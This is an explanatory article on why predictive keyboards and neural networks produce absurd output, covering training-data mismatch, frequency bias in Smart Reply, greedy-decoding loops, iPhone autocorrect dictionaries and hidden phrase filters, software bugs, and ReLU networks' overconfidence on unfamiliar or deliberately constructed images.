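Next-word suggestions depend entirely on the language model, so they are especially likely to go wrong when the training text differs from what people type. Vertanen and Kristensson (2019), in *Mining, analyzing, and modeling text written on mobile devices*, identified public text that people had certainly written on phones by the signature that some forum apps add to a post, such as "Sent from my iPhone using Tapatalk". They searched for the signatures of 300 devices and crawled the forums they found, collecting 6.8 million posts from 9,462 sites, including posts without a signature for comparison. The posts written on iPhones alone contained 341,000 sentences.

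Vertanen and Kristensson then tested a touchscreen keyboard with language models trained on different sources. A model trained only on news articles led to 75 per cent more recognition errors than one trained on a diverse mixture. This test measured how well the keyboard decoded typing, where the touches can partly make up for a poor language model. The keyboard has no touches to decode when it suggests the next word, so a poor model may well do more harm there. The mined text has its own bias, because posts on public forums, often about phones, differ from private messages to friends.

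A Google experiment suggests that even text typed on the right keyboard can differ slightly from what a network needs to learn. Hard and colleagues trained the same network once on users' phones and once on a server. The server version learned from 7.5 billion sentence fragments, averaging 4.1 words, which came only from Google's apps and from users who had agreed to share them. The two versions performed almost identically on more fragments of this kind. On text stored on users' phones, which was complete and came from all kinds of apps, the phone version's top suggestion was right 15.8 per cent of the time, against 15.0 per cent for the server version, although it had trained on less than a tenth as many sentences. However, the margins of error nearly cover this difference, and the training methods also differed slightly.

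### Why common phrases are a safe bet

In 2015 Google introduced Smart Reply, which suggested three short answers to an email. *Computer, respond to this email* (Google Research, 2015) describes an early prototype that tended to answer "I love you" to almost anything. The engineers found that it was producing likely replies, as they had trained it to do. "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common in email, so the system fell back on them when it was unsure.

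Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, show why this is a good strategy for a model scored on its predictions. They ranked a large set of possible replies by how common each one was, without using the incoming email. The reply the person actually sent was in the top ten 32 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for the finished neural network, which did use the email. Replies are otherwise hard to predict, since more than 40 per cent of those in a sample of 10 million short replies occurred only once.

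Google's remedy was to compare how likely each reply was after a particular email with how likely it was in general. Suppose the email asks about lunch on Tuesday, and the model produces these invented figures.

| Reply | Probability after this email | Probability in general | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I love you | 2% | 2% | 1 |
| Tuesday works for me | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |

"I love you" is the more probable reply, but it is no more likely than usual after this email. "Tuesday works for me" is twenty times as likely after this email as after an average one. Ranking by the full ratio, however, could put a very rare reply first despite its tiny probability. Kannan and colleagues applied only what they call light normalisation, which was enough to push "Yes!" out of the top ten replies to "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?".

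This is much the same fault as predicting "Kong" after "reading". In both cases, the model favors an output with a high overall frequency when the context gives it little information, and the fix is to give that frequency less weight.

Smart Reply also had protections that a suggestion bar usually lacks. It chose replies from a set that people had checked, so an ungrammatical or rude reply could not appear, however probable it was. A separate network decided whether to offer replies at all, and only about 11 per cent of messages got them. A keyboard that suggests a next word after nearly every word has to guess even in cases that Smart Reply could skip.

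### What happens when the user keeps tapping

In September 2014 Apple added next-word suggestions, called QuickType, to the iPhone. Language Log's *Predictive poetry* reproduces a conversation that two *Wall Street Journal* columnists, Geoffrey Fowler and Joanna Stern, made up from these suggestions. It includes the lines "Siri and I don't think that the government has been a good idea" and "I have a great way of saying the government has ordered a pizza."

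Any few neighbouring words in these lines are ordinary English, but the whole sentences make no sense, because a government is not an idea and does not order pizza. Language Log suspected that the columnists had edited or at least selected their examples, since text made this way usually contains grammatical errors too. A Twitter account that collected QuickType sentences posted a less polished one, which began "Sometimes I just want to see my friends are so cute". The words "my friends" can end "I just want to see my friends" and begin "my friends are so cute", so a model that relies mainly on the last few words can pass from one sentence into the other without producing an improbable word. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) quotes a trigram model trained on Jane Austen's novels that fails in the same way, describing people who "perceived a chaise and four to wish for".

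Small risks also accumulate. Suppose each new word fits the sentence with a probability of 0.9, as long as all the earlier words did. The probability that ten words in a row fit is then

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

and for twenty words it is about 0.12. For a chain of ten words to make sense nine times out of ten, each word would have to fit with a probability of about 0.99. The calculation covers only the time up to the first bad word, which then becomes part of the context for later suggestions.

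A chain of top suggestions can be unusual text even before it turns into nonsense. In the logged text from Google's keyboard, the network's top suggestion matched the word that people typed 16.4 per cent of the time. If those matches were independent, ten in a row would occur about once in 70 million stretches of ten words. Matches cluster in stock phrases, so such runs must be more common than that, but people very rarely write long passages in which every word is the most predictable one. A user who repeatedly taps the top suggestion produces such a passage, and the model then uses it as context for the next suggestion. The input becomes steadily less like the training text, although every word in it is common.

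This hardly matters in normal use, because people type most words themselves, and each of those words brings the context back to something a person would write.

### Why a chain of top suggestions ends in a loop

Greedy decoding means always taking the most probable next word. If the model uses a context of fixed length, a greedy chain that does not stop must eventually repeat the same sequence of words forever, because the number of possible contexts is finite.

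Let the vocabulary contain *V* words, and let the model choose each word from the previous *k* words. Call the last *k* words at step *t* the context *s*ₜ. The most probable next word depends only on *s*ₜ, provided the software settles ties by a fixed rule. Adding that word and dropping the oldest one gives the next context, so there is a fixed function *F* with

$$s_{t+1}=F(s_t)$$

There are only *V*ᵏ possible contexts. Among the first *V*ᵏ + 1 contexts in the chain, at least two must therefore be identical, say *s*ᵢ and a later *s*ⱼ. Then

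$$s_{i+1}=F(s_i)=F(s_j)=s_{j+1}$$

and the same holds at every later step. Whatever followed the first occurrence follows the second, and the stretch between them repeats without end.

With a context of one word, the loop can be very short. If "day" is the most probable word after "the", "of" after "day", and "the" after "of", the chain runs "the day of the day of the day". Once the last *k* words of two chains match, the chains continue identically, even if they began differently. A Language Log reader started chains of suggestions on a Windows phone with "Sometimes", "If" and "Chinese", and all three reached "a good day".

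The proof guarantees that the chain will loop, but not that it will loop early. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a context of four words, there are 10¹⁶ possible contexts. If *F* led from each context to another at random, the first repeated context would appear after about 125 million words on average. Real chains can loop far sooner because the top suggestions come from a small set of common words, so the same short contexts recur often.

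Cook's example from Apple's model shows the effect of a longer context. The words "the day of the" occur twice in the example, followed first by "day" and then by "week". A greedy model with a context of four words would have had to choose "day" both times. If its other choices had matched those of Apple's model, it would have repeated "day and the day of the" forever. Apple's model avoided this loop because it used at least one earlier word, which was "is" in one case and "and" in the other. It drifted instead, and soon produced "a good thing I have to do is get a new one", in which "a good thing" and "thing I have to do" share the word "thing".

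The proof also covers a transformer once its text is longer than its context window and the software keeps only the most recent tokens. It covers a recurrent network too, which has no such window, because a computer stores the network's running summary with limited precision and the number of possible states is therefore finite. But networks of this size have so many possible contexts or states that the proof doesn't explain the loops they produce in practice.

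### Why repetition reinforces itself

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues had a 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue 5,000 web passages by up to 200 tokens each. They counted a continuation as stuck if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also measured perplexity, which expresses how predictable a text is to the model. A perplexity of 12 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 12 equally likely tokens.

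| Text | Stuck in a loop | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Random choice among all tokens | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Beam search keeps several promising continuations at once (16 in this test) and finally picks the most probable. Like greedy decoding, it is meant to find highly probable text, but it looks further ahead. In one example it repeated the name of a Mexican university to the end of the text. Choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities avoided loops, but produced text that was less predictable than human writing and often incoherent. One continuation about stranded whales invented an animal called the "umidauda". Each of the tens of thousands of unlikely tokens has a tiny probability, but their combined probability is high enough that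 the model regularly picks one.

Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, finds the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 95 per cent, then picks at random from that set in proportion to the probabilities. Text generated this way came closest to human text in predictability. For a single keyboard suggestion, though, the most probable word is a better choice, because it is the most likely to be right if the model's probabilities are accurate. But a user who accepts the most probable word fifty times in a row gets bad results.

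Holtzman and colleagues suggest that human text is not the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. This does not explain why the model repeats whole phrases. For that, they point to a feedback effect in which each repetition of a phrase in the context makes the model give it a higher probability of occurring again. They found this for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random ones. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1 as the sentence "Answer is A" was repeated. Ten repetitions made sentences much more probable in every model tested, whatever its size.

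An n-gram model with fixed counts gives a phrase the same probability the hundredth time as the first, and loops only because the same context returns. In a neural network, each repetition makes the loop harder to leave. Greedy decoding cannot leave it while the repeated word remains the most probable. Sampling can leave it because it picks words at random according to their probabilities. If each next word in the loop has a probability of 0.98, sampling will leave the loop after about fifty words on average.

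Researchers have traced the feedback to several causes. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue that the standard goal of predicting the next word in human text leaves too much probability on repetitions and frequent words. When they added a penalty for such words during training, the model's text became less repetitive, even with greedy decoding. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) puts more weight on the training data. Across five datasets, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text. These explanations are compatible, since a model trained to predict human text will learn to copy from the context if copying often gives the right answer.

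*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu et al., 2022) explains why greedy decoding is so vulnerable to loops. Xu and colleagues repeated sentences from an encyclopedia in a model's context and found that repetition increased a sentence's probability more when that probability was higher to begin with. Greedy decoding picks the most probable word at each step, so it produces the high-probability sentences that are most likely to start a loop.

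The effect also occurs in speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) examines models that can listen and speak at the same time. The models most often repeated short, common words, such as "of", "then", "you" and "yeah". In one model, the word that would dominate a loop became more frequent before the loop began. The researchers then inserted the word "purple", which had not come up in the conversation, and counted how often two models said it over the next 20 seconds. The more often they had inserted it, the more often both models repeated it.

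## Absurd suggestions caused by personal dictionaries, word filters and software faults

A keyboard can also produce nonsense from ordinary input. iPhones have garbled words as common as "please" and "I". The cause may be a word the phone learned from its owner, a filter that keeps certain words out of suggestions, or a software fault. Each has a different remedy, so a few simple tests can often tell them apart.

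### How a typo becomes a known word

Ken Kocienda, who created the iPhone's autocorrection, described its dictionaries in an interview summarised in iDrop News' *Inventor of the iPhone's Autocorrect Feature Explains How It Works*. One is fixed and had more than 70,000 words when the iPhone launched. Another starts empty and fills with words the phone's owner uses, including names from contacts, emails and messages. If the owner types an unknown word at least three times, the phone adds it and stops trying to change it.

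This rule helps people with unusual names, but it cannot distinguish a name from a repeated typo, because both are strings missing from the fixed dictionary that the user typed and left in place. Suppose someone often hits A instead of the neighbouring S and types "pleaae". The keyboard normally corrects this, but if it fails to do so three times and the user doesn't notice, "pleaae" becomes a known word. The keyboard is then less likely to correct it, because it avoids changing words it treats as valid, and it can also suggest "pleaae".

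In a March 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article by Nicole Nguyen, also published in Mint, the Denver writer David Obuchowski said that his iPhone changed "please" to "Pleaae". A search of his messages showed that he had sent the typo more than 50 times since November 2025, sometimes in very personal conversations. An Apple spokeswoman told Nguyen that users' common spelling errors might cause some autocorrect problems, and that unusual vocabulary can enter the personal dictionary. It is an inference that Obuchowski's phone learned "Pleaae" in this way.

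Learning explains why a phone would leave "pleaae" alone, but it less easily explains Obuchowski's complaint that his phone replaced a correctly typed "please". In the touch model that Google once used, a finger on the exact centre of S favours S over A by about five to one. For the phone to make that change, its language model would have to rate "pleaae" more than five times as probable as "please", or about sixteen times if the keyboard also required a margin of 3 to 1 before changing a valid word. This could happen if the phone counted each "Pleaae" it inserted as its owner's choice, since every unnoticed error would then make the next one more likely. Or his thumb may sometimes have hit A and the phone no longer corrected it, which would produce the same sent messages.

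Other errors in the article probably have different causes. Mariel Loveland, a singer-songwriter in New York, said that her phone changed "tour" to "your". Nguyen typed "Tour is great" on her own phone and got "Your is great". Because the error occurred on two phones, a misspelling learned by one of them is an unlikely cause. T and Y are adjacent on the keyboard and "your" is much more common than "tour", so the software may have given too much weight to the more common word. Apple did not explain this error specifically.

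Nguyen's phone also changed the surname of the tennis player Carlos Alcaraz to "Alcatraz". Here the input probably was unfamiliar, because a keyboard has less evidence for a rare surname than for a famous prison. The error stopped after she added Alcaraz to her contacts, which is good evidence that the phone had lacked the name.

Settings can produce similar results. An iDrop News writer who lives in Canada reports that his iPhone often changes ".ca", the ending of Canadian web addresses, to ".ça", which contains a French pronoun. This doesn't happen when he sets the language to American or British English. The iPhone also lets users define text replacements, such as a short code that expands into an address. These always take priority over autocorrection, so a forgotten replacement will keep changing the same word however carefully the user types it.

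A keyboard can even make suggestions based on another person's data. MacRumors' *Small Number of SwiftKey Users Discover App Leaked Private Data to Strangers* (2016) reports that the SwiftKey keyboard offered a few users the names, phone numbers and email details of people they didn't know. SwiftKey normally learned such details from each user's own texts and emails. A stranger's email address would have looked like a random guess by the model, but it was a real address shown to the wrong person.

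Users cannot inspect what an iPhone has learned. According to *How to Clear Keyboard History on iPhone* (Laukkonen, 2021), they can only reset the whole dictionary to its state on a new phone. This deletes useful words along with the typos, and users cannot undo it. Before resetting it, users can type the same sentence on another person's phone. If the error appears there too, the personal dictionary is probably not the cause.

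### How "ducking" came from a filter

Kocienda's team also gave the iPhone a dictionary of foul words that the keyboard should never complete. It was meant to stop a slip of the finger from D to the neighbouring F from turning a message to a grandmother about "duck boots" into something obscene.

A filter normally removes a candidate from the decoder's list, and the decoder takes the next one. If a user meant the swear word but touched the wrong key, the best correction is missing and "duck" or "ducking" moves up to first place. This would happen even if the language model had predicted the intended word correctly.

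Accounts differ on what happened to swear words that people typed correctly. KnowTechie's *Meet the guy responsible for your ducking iPhone autocorrect fails* says that the fixed dictionary included them, so autocorrection left them alone and changed only misspelt ones. CNET's *How to type swear words on your iPhone's new swipe keyboard*, from 2019, complains that the keyboard changed even correctly typed ones. Both accounts could be honest, because users cannot see exactly where their touches landed, and someone who remembers hitting F may have hit the edge of D.

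CNET's writer found it almost impossible to swipe a swear word on iOS 13, the first version with Apple's swipe keyboard. Adding the word as a text replacement helped, although it still took a few attempts before the keyboard produced it reliably. Joanna Stern, the journalist who interviewed Kocienda, got round the filter by entering her favourite swear words as contacts.

In June 2023 Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, announced that the iOS 17 keyboard would learn swear words from the user, as Prakash (2023) reports in *A 'ducking' annoying iPhone autocorrect issue is finally getting fixed*. *Phrases excluded from iPhone keyboard suggestions and swipe typing* (2026), an article on the site anoni.net, reports that keyboard code from iOS 26.3 still filters suggestions using labels on single words. The keyboard suggests a word labelled "vulgar" only after the user has typed it three times,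 and never suggests one labelled "offensive".

An older analysis by the *Daily Beast*, which Techlicious summarises, found more than 14,000 words that the iPhone would not suggest as corrections. They included "abortion", "murder" and "suicide", but most were obscure words such as "sempstress" and "nephrotoxin". A missing suggestion is therefore weak evidence of a deliberate filter, since the word may be left out because it is too rare.

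### Apple's list of phrases

In November 2026 a researcher, Derik Kauffman, published a much larger filter that Apple had not disclosed. His website, Swipeblocked, lists 4,513 English phrases from the keyboard data in iOS 27.0. The keyboard never suggests these phrases, and most cannot be entered by swiping, though typing them letter by letter always works. Many entries are slurs or refer to sex or drugs, but the list also includes "Tibetan independence", "school shooting", "tree hugger" and "iMessage isn't working".

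The site shows that when someone types "NSA" and swipes "spies", the keyboard writes "NSA spores". "Spies" and "spores" have little in common in meaning, but they have the same ideal path on a QWERTY keyboard, from S to P, along the top row to E, and back to S. "Spires" has this path too. Suppose, with invented figures, that the keyboard calculates these probabilities before it applies the filter.

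| Word after "NSA" | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| spies | 95% | removed |
| spores | 2% | 40% |
| spires | 1% | 20% |
| all other words | 2% | 40% |

"Spores" rises from 2 to 40 per cent without any new evidence for it, because the remaining words now share all the probability. A swipe leaves no typed text to fall back on, so the keyboard has to enter one of the remaining words.

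Reuters tested some of the phrases on an iPhone. The results below come from its report, which Hindustan Times published as *Apple's autocomplete restrictions include 'Dictator Trump' and 'Sleepy Joe,' researcher finds*.

| Phrase swiped | Typical result |
|---|---|
| United Ireland | United Iceland |
| Tibetan independence | Tibetan independences |
| white man | white mean |
| sleepy Joe | Sleepy hope |
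| read gay smut | Read gay Smit |

If the user swiped accurately, a keyboard that relied on the swipe alone should have chosen "United Ireland" over "United Iceland". To swipe "Ireland", the finger can move straight along the top row from I to E, passing R on the way. "Iceland" needs a detour to C, on the bottom row.

Reuters could also swipe "red man" and "blue man" without difficulty. Those phrases are less common than "white man", so an ordinary language model should make them harder to enter. They were easier, which suggests a rule specific to "white man".

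The filter can also change a word the user has already entered. When someone swipes "conspiracy" after "Left wing", the keyboard changes "wing" to "wrong". According to the anoni.net article, Kauffman's technical notes explain part of this. Before the keyboard offers a candidate, it checks the sequences of two to six words that the candidate would complete. The filter's list includes "left wing conspiracy" but not "left wrong conspiracy". The rest is an inference. Few words resemble a swipe as long as "conspiracy", whereas "wing" and "wrong" have similar paths, so changing the earlier word may give the best permitted combination.

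The rules match exact sequences, so small changes to a phrase can bypass them. The list includes "Taiwan is country" but not "Taiwan is a country". Other entries affect only suggestions, so a user can swipe "make America great again" even though the keyboard won't suggest the last word. Teknofilo's *El iPhone tiene una lista oculta de 4.513 frases* attributes this to a second, smaller table that Apple uses for swiping.

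### How reliable the decoded list is

Apple's files store each phrase only as a 32-bit fingerprint, a number calculated from the phrase by a formula. Nobody can turn this number directly back into words, so Kauffman generated possible phrases, calculated their fingerprints and checked which ones appeared in Apple's table.

There are about 4.3 billion possible fingerprints. If the English table has about 4,500, a random phrase has roughly a one in a million chance of matching one by accident, so someone who tests hundreds of millions of phrases should expect hundreds of accidental matches. The anoni.net article reports 176 meaningless strings that match the English table by coincidence. The iPhone blocks these too, because it checks only the fingerprint. Chance could explain an occasional odd entry, but not thousands of phrases on a few recurring subjects.

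Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, told Reuters that he had separately recovered the list, with a near-perfect match. The phrases Reuters tried also behaved largely as expected from the list. Teknofilo cautions that testers have checked only a selection of phrases on iPhones and in Apple's simulator. The number of entries may be higher, because *Full list* leaves out those Kauffman could not decode.

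Apple has similar lists for 27 other languages and scripts. Kauffman put the total across languages at about 100,000 words and phrases, excluding Chinese characters, and called this estimate conservative. If all 28 lists were as long as the English one, they would contain about 126,000 entries. Many are about that long, but the Hebrew list has only six. The total also depends on how one counts variants, since an entry such as "sleepy Joe" also covers "sleepier Joe".

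Reuters reports that Kauffman first noticed his swipes failing on "bad boy" but not "bad girl", whereas Swipeblocked lists "bad girl" as blocked and "bad boy" as allowed. Swipeblocked is the better source here because Kauffman decoded its entries from Apple's data, and Teknofilo also gives "bad girl" as the blocked phrase. Both Reuters and Swipeblocked give "white man" as blocked and "black man" as allowed.

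Apple may not have chosen each of these pairs individually. The list combines "illegal" with "immunization" as well as with "immigrant" and "alien", and it blocks "Tamil heartland" as well as "Tamil militant". Teknofilo notes that some entries seem to come from templates, which would explain the odd combinations. Swipeblocked warns that the presence of a phrase does not show why Apple added it.

Apple told Reuters that it had set up the keyboard to avoid suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive, and that users could always type specific words and override suggestions. It did not confirm this particular list, or comment on its size, its contents or why it included political terms.

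Kauffman called the filter "a very light-touch form of censorship", while an editor at *Macworld* denied that it was a censorship list, since people can still type anything. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, saw a case for curbing unwanted suggestions but thought users should know about the list and be able to customise it. Secrecy also makes odd suggestions harder to diagnose, because a user who gets "United Iceland" and has never heard of a filter will naturally blame a bad model or a typing mistake.

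The filter also changes over time. According to the anoni.net article, the English list had about 1,700 phrases in 2020, and Apple updates it through background downloads and new versions of iOS. "President Trump" was on it from 2022 until iOS 26.3. A phrase can therefore become harder or easier to swipe even when neither the user nor the language model has changed.

A filter can also leave the user with no suggestion. If a Chinese word is on the filter's list, the keyboard still offers it when someone types it in pinyin, the system for writing Chinese in Latin letters. But once the user picks the word, the keyboard stops suggesting what comes next. An English keyboard that offered nothing when someone swiped a blocked word would avoid "NSA spores", but the user would have to enter the word again.

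### When the software loses or changes letters

Some nonsense begins before the decoder chooses a word. Nguyen reports that when people typed quickly on an iPhone, a key sometimes lit up and expanded but its letter did not appear in the text. In one of her tests, the keyboard dropped the "w" from "because we". An Apple spokeswoman confirmed that this was a bug and said the missing letters made it harder for autocorrection to guess the intended word.

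When a keyboard fails to record some key presses, the missing letters can make a common phrase unfamiliar to the decoder, as typos can, even though the user pressed the right keys. A better language model might correct more of these words, but the proper fix is to record every key press.

Apple fixed the bug in iOS 26.4, in March 2026. Nguyen compared an updated phone with one running older software and found that the updated phone made slightly fewer errors. The older phone produced more gibberish phrases, but the updated one still got single words wrong. Apple said that autocorrection still used the machine learning models it had introduced in 2024, so the remaining errors are unsurprising. The fix restored missing letters but did not change how the keyboard chose between words.

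Complaints had grown after Apple released iOS 26 in September 2025. A video from that autumn appeared to show an iPhone misspelling "thumb" as the user typed it. Many people blamed autocorrect, but Apple said it was not involved. Nguyen later had a similar problem when she pressed P and the phone typed O. Apple told her that this was separate from the bug it had fixed in iOS 26.4, but her article gives no cause. The phone may have registered her touch in the wrong place, or her finger may have landed closer to O than she thought.

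The clearest example of a software fault dates from November 2017, when some iPhones and iPads running iOS 11.1 replaced the letter "i" with a capital "A" followed by a symbol, often a question mark in a box. Apple recommended a text replacement as a temporary remedy and fixed the bug within days in iOS 11.1.1. The evidence points to a fault rather than unfamiliar input, because the word "I" is common in any English training data and the same output appeared on many people's devices at about the same time.

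Dictation can go wrong in similar ways. In 2025, users reported that their iPhones briefly displayed "Trump" when they dictated "racist". Apple called this an error and said it had fixed it. TechRadar's *'A very light-touch form of censorship'* describes the reverse, with "Trump" turning into "racist", but Reuters' account matches users' original complaints.

### Telling the causes apart

Typing a word letter by letter is the quickest test for a swiping problem, but it can't show whether a filter is responsible. In Digital Trends' *My iPhone's keyboard is driving me crazy*, Andy Boxall describes a phone that kept writing "Abe" when he swiped "and". The problem went away when he tapped the letters, as it would with a blocked phrase. But it happened in all kinds of sentences, and less often when he swiped carefully over A, N and D, which both suggest an imprecise swipe. The two swipe paths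 are close because B is next to N and E is next to D.

Changing one context word helps to distinguish a filter from a misread swipe. If "white man" fails but "red man" works, a filter is likely, particularly when the phrase that works is the rarer one. If "man" fails after almost any word, the swipe is more likely the cause. For tapped words, the user can turn off autocorrection and retype the sentence. Any wrong letters that still appear come from the user's touches or from how the phone recorded them.

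Two causes can also act together, for example when a phone drops a letter and then learns the resulting typo. A remedy that works doesn't always reveal the cause, because a text replacement can mask the effects of a learned misspelling, a word filter or a bug.

| Cause | Typical sign | Simple test |
|---|---|---|
| Learned misspelling | The same typo keeps returning on one phone | Try another phone, then reset the keyboard dictionary |
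| Text replacement or extra language | The same change every time, or foreign accents | Delete the replacement or turn off the language |
| Name or word missing from the dictionary | A carefully typed name turns into a common word | Add the name to contacts |
| Common word with a similar spelling | "Tour" becomes "your", on other phones too | Turn off autocorrection and type the word again |
| Swear-word filter | A mistyped swear word becomes a harmless one | Type the exact word several times, then see if the phone suggests it |
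| Phrase filter | A well-known phrase fails when swiped but works when typed | Change one context word and swipe again |
| Ambiguous swipe | A word with a similar path appears in many contexts | Swipe more slowly, or tap the letters |
| Lost or changed letters | Letters are missing or wrong before any correction | Turn off autocorrection, type quickly and compare after an update |
| Faulty replacement | Many people see the same odd symbols after an update | Check for a known bug and install the fix |

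## Why a neural network can be most confident where it has seen nothing

A neural network can be almost certain about an input that resembles none of its training examples. Confidence often falls on unfamiliar input, but not always, so software can't catch every absurd answer by discarding the low-confidence ones. For one common kind of network, researchers have proved that unfamiliar inputs with high-confidence answers exist in nearly every direction. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, because strange images are easy to make and the results are easy to measure.

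### Functions made of flat pieces

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A popular function is ReLU ("rectified linear unit"), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A tiny network might have one input, *x*, and two such units. The first computes *x* and the second computes *x* − 2, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. The network's output is the first unit's output minus half of the second's.

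| Input | Units with a positive result | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | None | 0 |
| 0 to 2 | First | *x* |
| Above 2 | Both | 0.5*x* + 1 |

The graph of this function has three straight pieces, and its slope is constant for *x* above 2. If all the training examples lay between 0 and 5, training would have fitted the last piece only to the examples between 2 and 5. That piece still continues to infinity, and gives an output of 51 when *x* is 100. The line through the children's heights went wrong in the same way when extended to age sixty.

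With many inputs, the straight lines become flat surfaces, each covering a region with straight edges. The same units have positive results throughout a region, so every output there is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. *N* units allow at most 2ᴺ combinations of positive and zero results, so the number of regions is finite and the outermost ones extend to infinity.

### Why confidence tends to one

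Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved what this means for a classifier that uses softmax. Take almost any input *x* and multiply all its numbers by a factor *t*. As *t* grows, the probability of one class, *k*, tends to one:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} p_k(tx) = 1$$

For an image, this means making every pixel *t* times as bright.

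The theorem applies only to networks made of flat pieces and to inputs that can grow without limit. It also requires that no two classes have logits with exactly the same slopes within a region, because the gap between them would then never change. Hein and colleagues consider identical slopes hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, and they would affect only the region where they occurred. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which two logits tie for the largest slope.

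The proof has four steps.

1. Follow the straight line from zero through *x* and onwards. Each region is convex, so a straight line that leaves it cannot come back. Since there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, the logit of each class *j* changes at a constant rate. It equals *s*ⱼ*t* + *c*ⱼ, where *s*ⱼ is its slope in this direction and *c*ⱼ is a constant.
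3. Unless there is a tie, one class *k* has the largest slope. Its lead over any other class *j* is (*s*ₖ − *s*ⱼ)*t* + (*c*ₖ − *c*ⱼ), which grows without limit whatever the constants are.
4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. The probability of class *k* is

$$p_k = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq k} e^{-\left[(s_k-s_j)t+(c_k-c_j)\right]}}$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero as *t* grows.

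Suppose that a network with two classes has logits of 0.5*t* and 0.2*t* in some direction.

| *t* | Logits | Gap | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 10 | 5 and 2 | 3 | 95% |
| 30 | 15 and 6 | 9 | 99.99% |

If all the training examples in this direction had a *t* below 3, the network's confidence on them would never exceed 71 per cent. It would be far more confident at *t* = 30, where it had no examples.

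Confidence can grow even when both logits fall. Logits of −0.2*t* and −0.5*t* have the same gap as 0.5*t* and 0.2*t*, so they give the same confidence, and the network predicts the class whose logit falls more slowly. The predicted class can also change with distance from the data. If the second logit were 0.2*t* + 1.5, the second class would have a probability of 77 per cent at *t* = 1. The two classes would be equally likely at *t* = 5, and the first would have a probability of 99.9 per cent at *t* = 30.

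Engineers sometimes reduce overconfidence by dividing all logits by a constant, but the network still becomes overconfident on inputs farther from its training data. If they divided by 2, the network in the table would reach 99.99 per cent confidence at *t* = 60.

A radial basis function network, by contrast, becomes less confident far from its training examples. Each logit is a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions, each centred on a training example and shrinking rapidly with distance from it. Hein and colleagues prove that far from all the examples the logits become nearly equal, so softmax divides the probability almost evenly. If the largest possible gap between two logits is 10*e*^(−*r*²), where *r* is the distance to the nearest example, a two-class classifier could be 97.5 per cent confident at a distance of 1, but no more than 50.03 per cent confident at a distance of 3.

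### How confident image networks are on unfamiliar images

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to valid images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and so their values cannot grow without limit. They separately measured how confident ReLU networks were on images from other collections and on smoothed random noise. They also used a program to alter the noise to make confidence as high as possible, changing each pixel by up to 30 per cent of the brightness range. The table gives the average probability of the top class.

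| Trained on | New images of the same kind | Images from other collections | Noise | Noise altered to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 49.2–82.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 72.0% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of object | 94.9% | 73.8–80.0% | 82.5% | 100% |
| A hundred kinds of object | 75.1% | 53.1–59.2% | 61.4% | 100% |

Every network was less confident, on average, on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, but still much too confident. Confidence split evenly between the classes would be 10 per cent for ten classes and 1 per cent for a hundred. The digit network was more confident on handwritten letters (82.1 per cent) than on pictures of clothing (65.4 per cent), presumably because letters contain strokes similar to those in digits. The figures depend heavily on the network and the type of noise. The digit network that Hendrycks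 and Gimpel tested was about twice as confident on noise as this one.

The last column shows that there are inputs close to ordinary noise for which a network is almost totally confident. A program searched for these inputs, so the column does not show how often a network would receive one by chance.

Hein and colleagues also tested the theorem by multiplying random noise by a growing factor until confidence reached 99.9 per cent. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network, between 8 and 10 for the two object networks, and 28 for the house-number network. Most results were no longer valid images, because some pixels were brighter than the maximum. But when the researchers brought the pixel values back into the valid range, confidence was still above 95 per cent for at least 98.7 per cent of the images in each case. Even networks trained to be unsure about noise eventually reached 99.9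 per cent, though usually at a larger factor.

### Images made to fool a network

Several years before the theorem, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reported meaningless but valid images that networks classified with very high confidence. The program that produced them was modelled on evolution. It kept the best image so far for each class, made random changes to one of these images, and stored the new version in every class where the network gave it a higher probability than the current best. For a network that read handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network classified with at least 99.99 per cent confidence.

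A larger network, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with images that looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds, its median confidence in these images was 21.6 per cent, although for 45 classes its confidence in an image reached at least 99 per cent. Images built from regular patterns fooled it much more easily, with a median confidence of 88.1 per cent after 5,000 rounds.

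Many of these patterns contained a few features of the class. The "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on a white background. Some patterns repeated a feature many times, and removing the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. This suggests that the network added up evidence from local details, whether or not they formed a plausible object.

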